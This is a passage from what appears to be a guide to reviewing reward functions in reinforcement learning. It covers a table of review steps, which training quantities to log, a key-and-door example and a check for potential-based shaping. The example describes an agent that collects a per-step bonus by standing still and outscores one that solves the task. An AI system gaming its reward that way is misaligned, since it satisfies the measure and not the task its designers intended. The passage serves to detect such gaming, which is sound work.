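| 2. Check the totals | Use the known ranges; confirm how the code applies the sum | Limit each module's output; look for loops | Find every term's maximum; look for loops |
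| 3. Replay recorded behaviour | Compare feature totals | Compare module totals | Add a log for each term, then compare |
| 4. Train briefly | Several seeds and layouts | The same, with and without the changed module | The same, with several candidate programs |
| 5. Repeat from a partly trained agent | When the weights change | When a module or weight changes | When any line changes |
| 6. Train fully | New seeds and an unused measure | The same | The same |

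Steps 4 to 6 should include an agent trained on the task reward alone, if such an agent can learn the task at all. After steps 4 and 6, someone should watch recordings of both ordinary episodes and the best ones. If the reward has to work with another algorithm or discount factor, the reviewer needs to repeat the training steps with that algorithm or discount factor.

### What to log during training

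The training program should log the written return, the success rate, the length of episodes and the contribution of each term separately. Consider the key-and-door program with a bonus of 0.02 per step for holding the key, and suppose that episodes now end after 360 steps. An agent that solves the task is compared here with one that opens the door and then stands still. The returns are without discounting:

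| Logged quantity | Solves the task | Stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Written return | 1.77 | 7.57 |
| Success | 100% | 0% |
| Episode length | 20 | 360 |
| Share of return from holding the key | 18% | 94% |

If the return from the written reward rises while the success rate stays flat, the agent may be collecting bonuses instead of finishing the task, or it may be learning the task's early stages. Counting events helps to distinguish the two. The agent is probably making progress if it picks up the key in more and more episodes, but probably isn't if a growing share of its return comes from a reward given at every step.

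If a term other than the reward for success dominates the return, that is a warning sign. The reviewer should also log how much each term varies, since averages can be misleading.

In tasks with a goal to reach, episodes that grow longer suggest that the agent is delaying the end to collect more reward. For a robot that has to stay upright, longer episodes usually mean that it falls less often.

With potential-based shaping, the program can log a more exact check. In every episode that ends with a potential of 0, the discounted return from the written reward minus the discounted return from the task reward should equal −Φ(s_0), where Φ(s_0) is the starting potential. If such an episode also starts with a potential of 0 but the difference is 0.2, the shaping code contains an error, such as a changed potential or a missing deduction on the last step.
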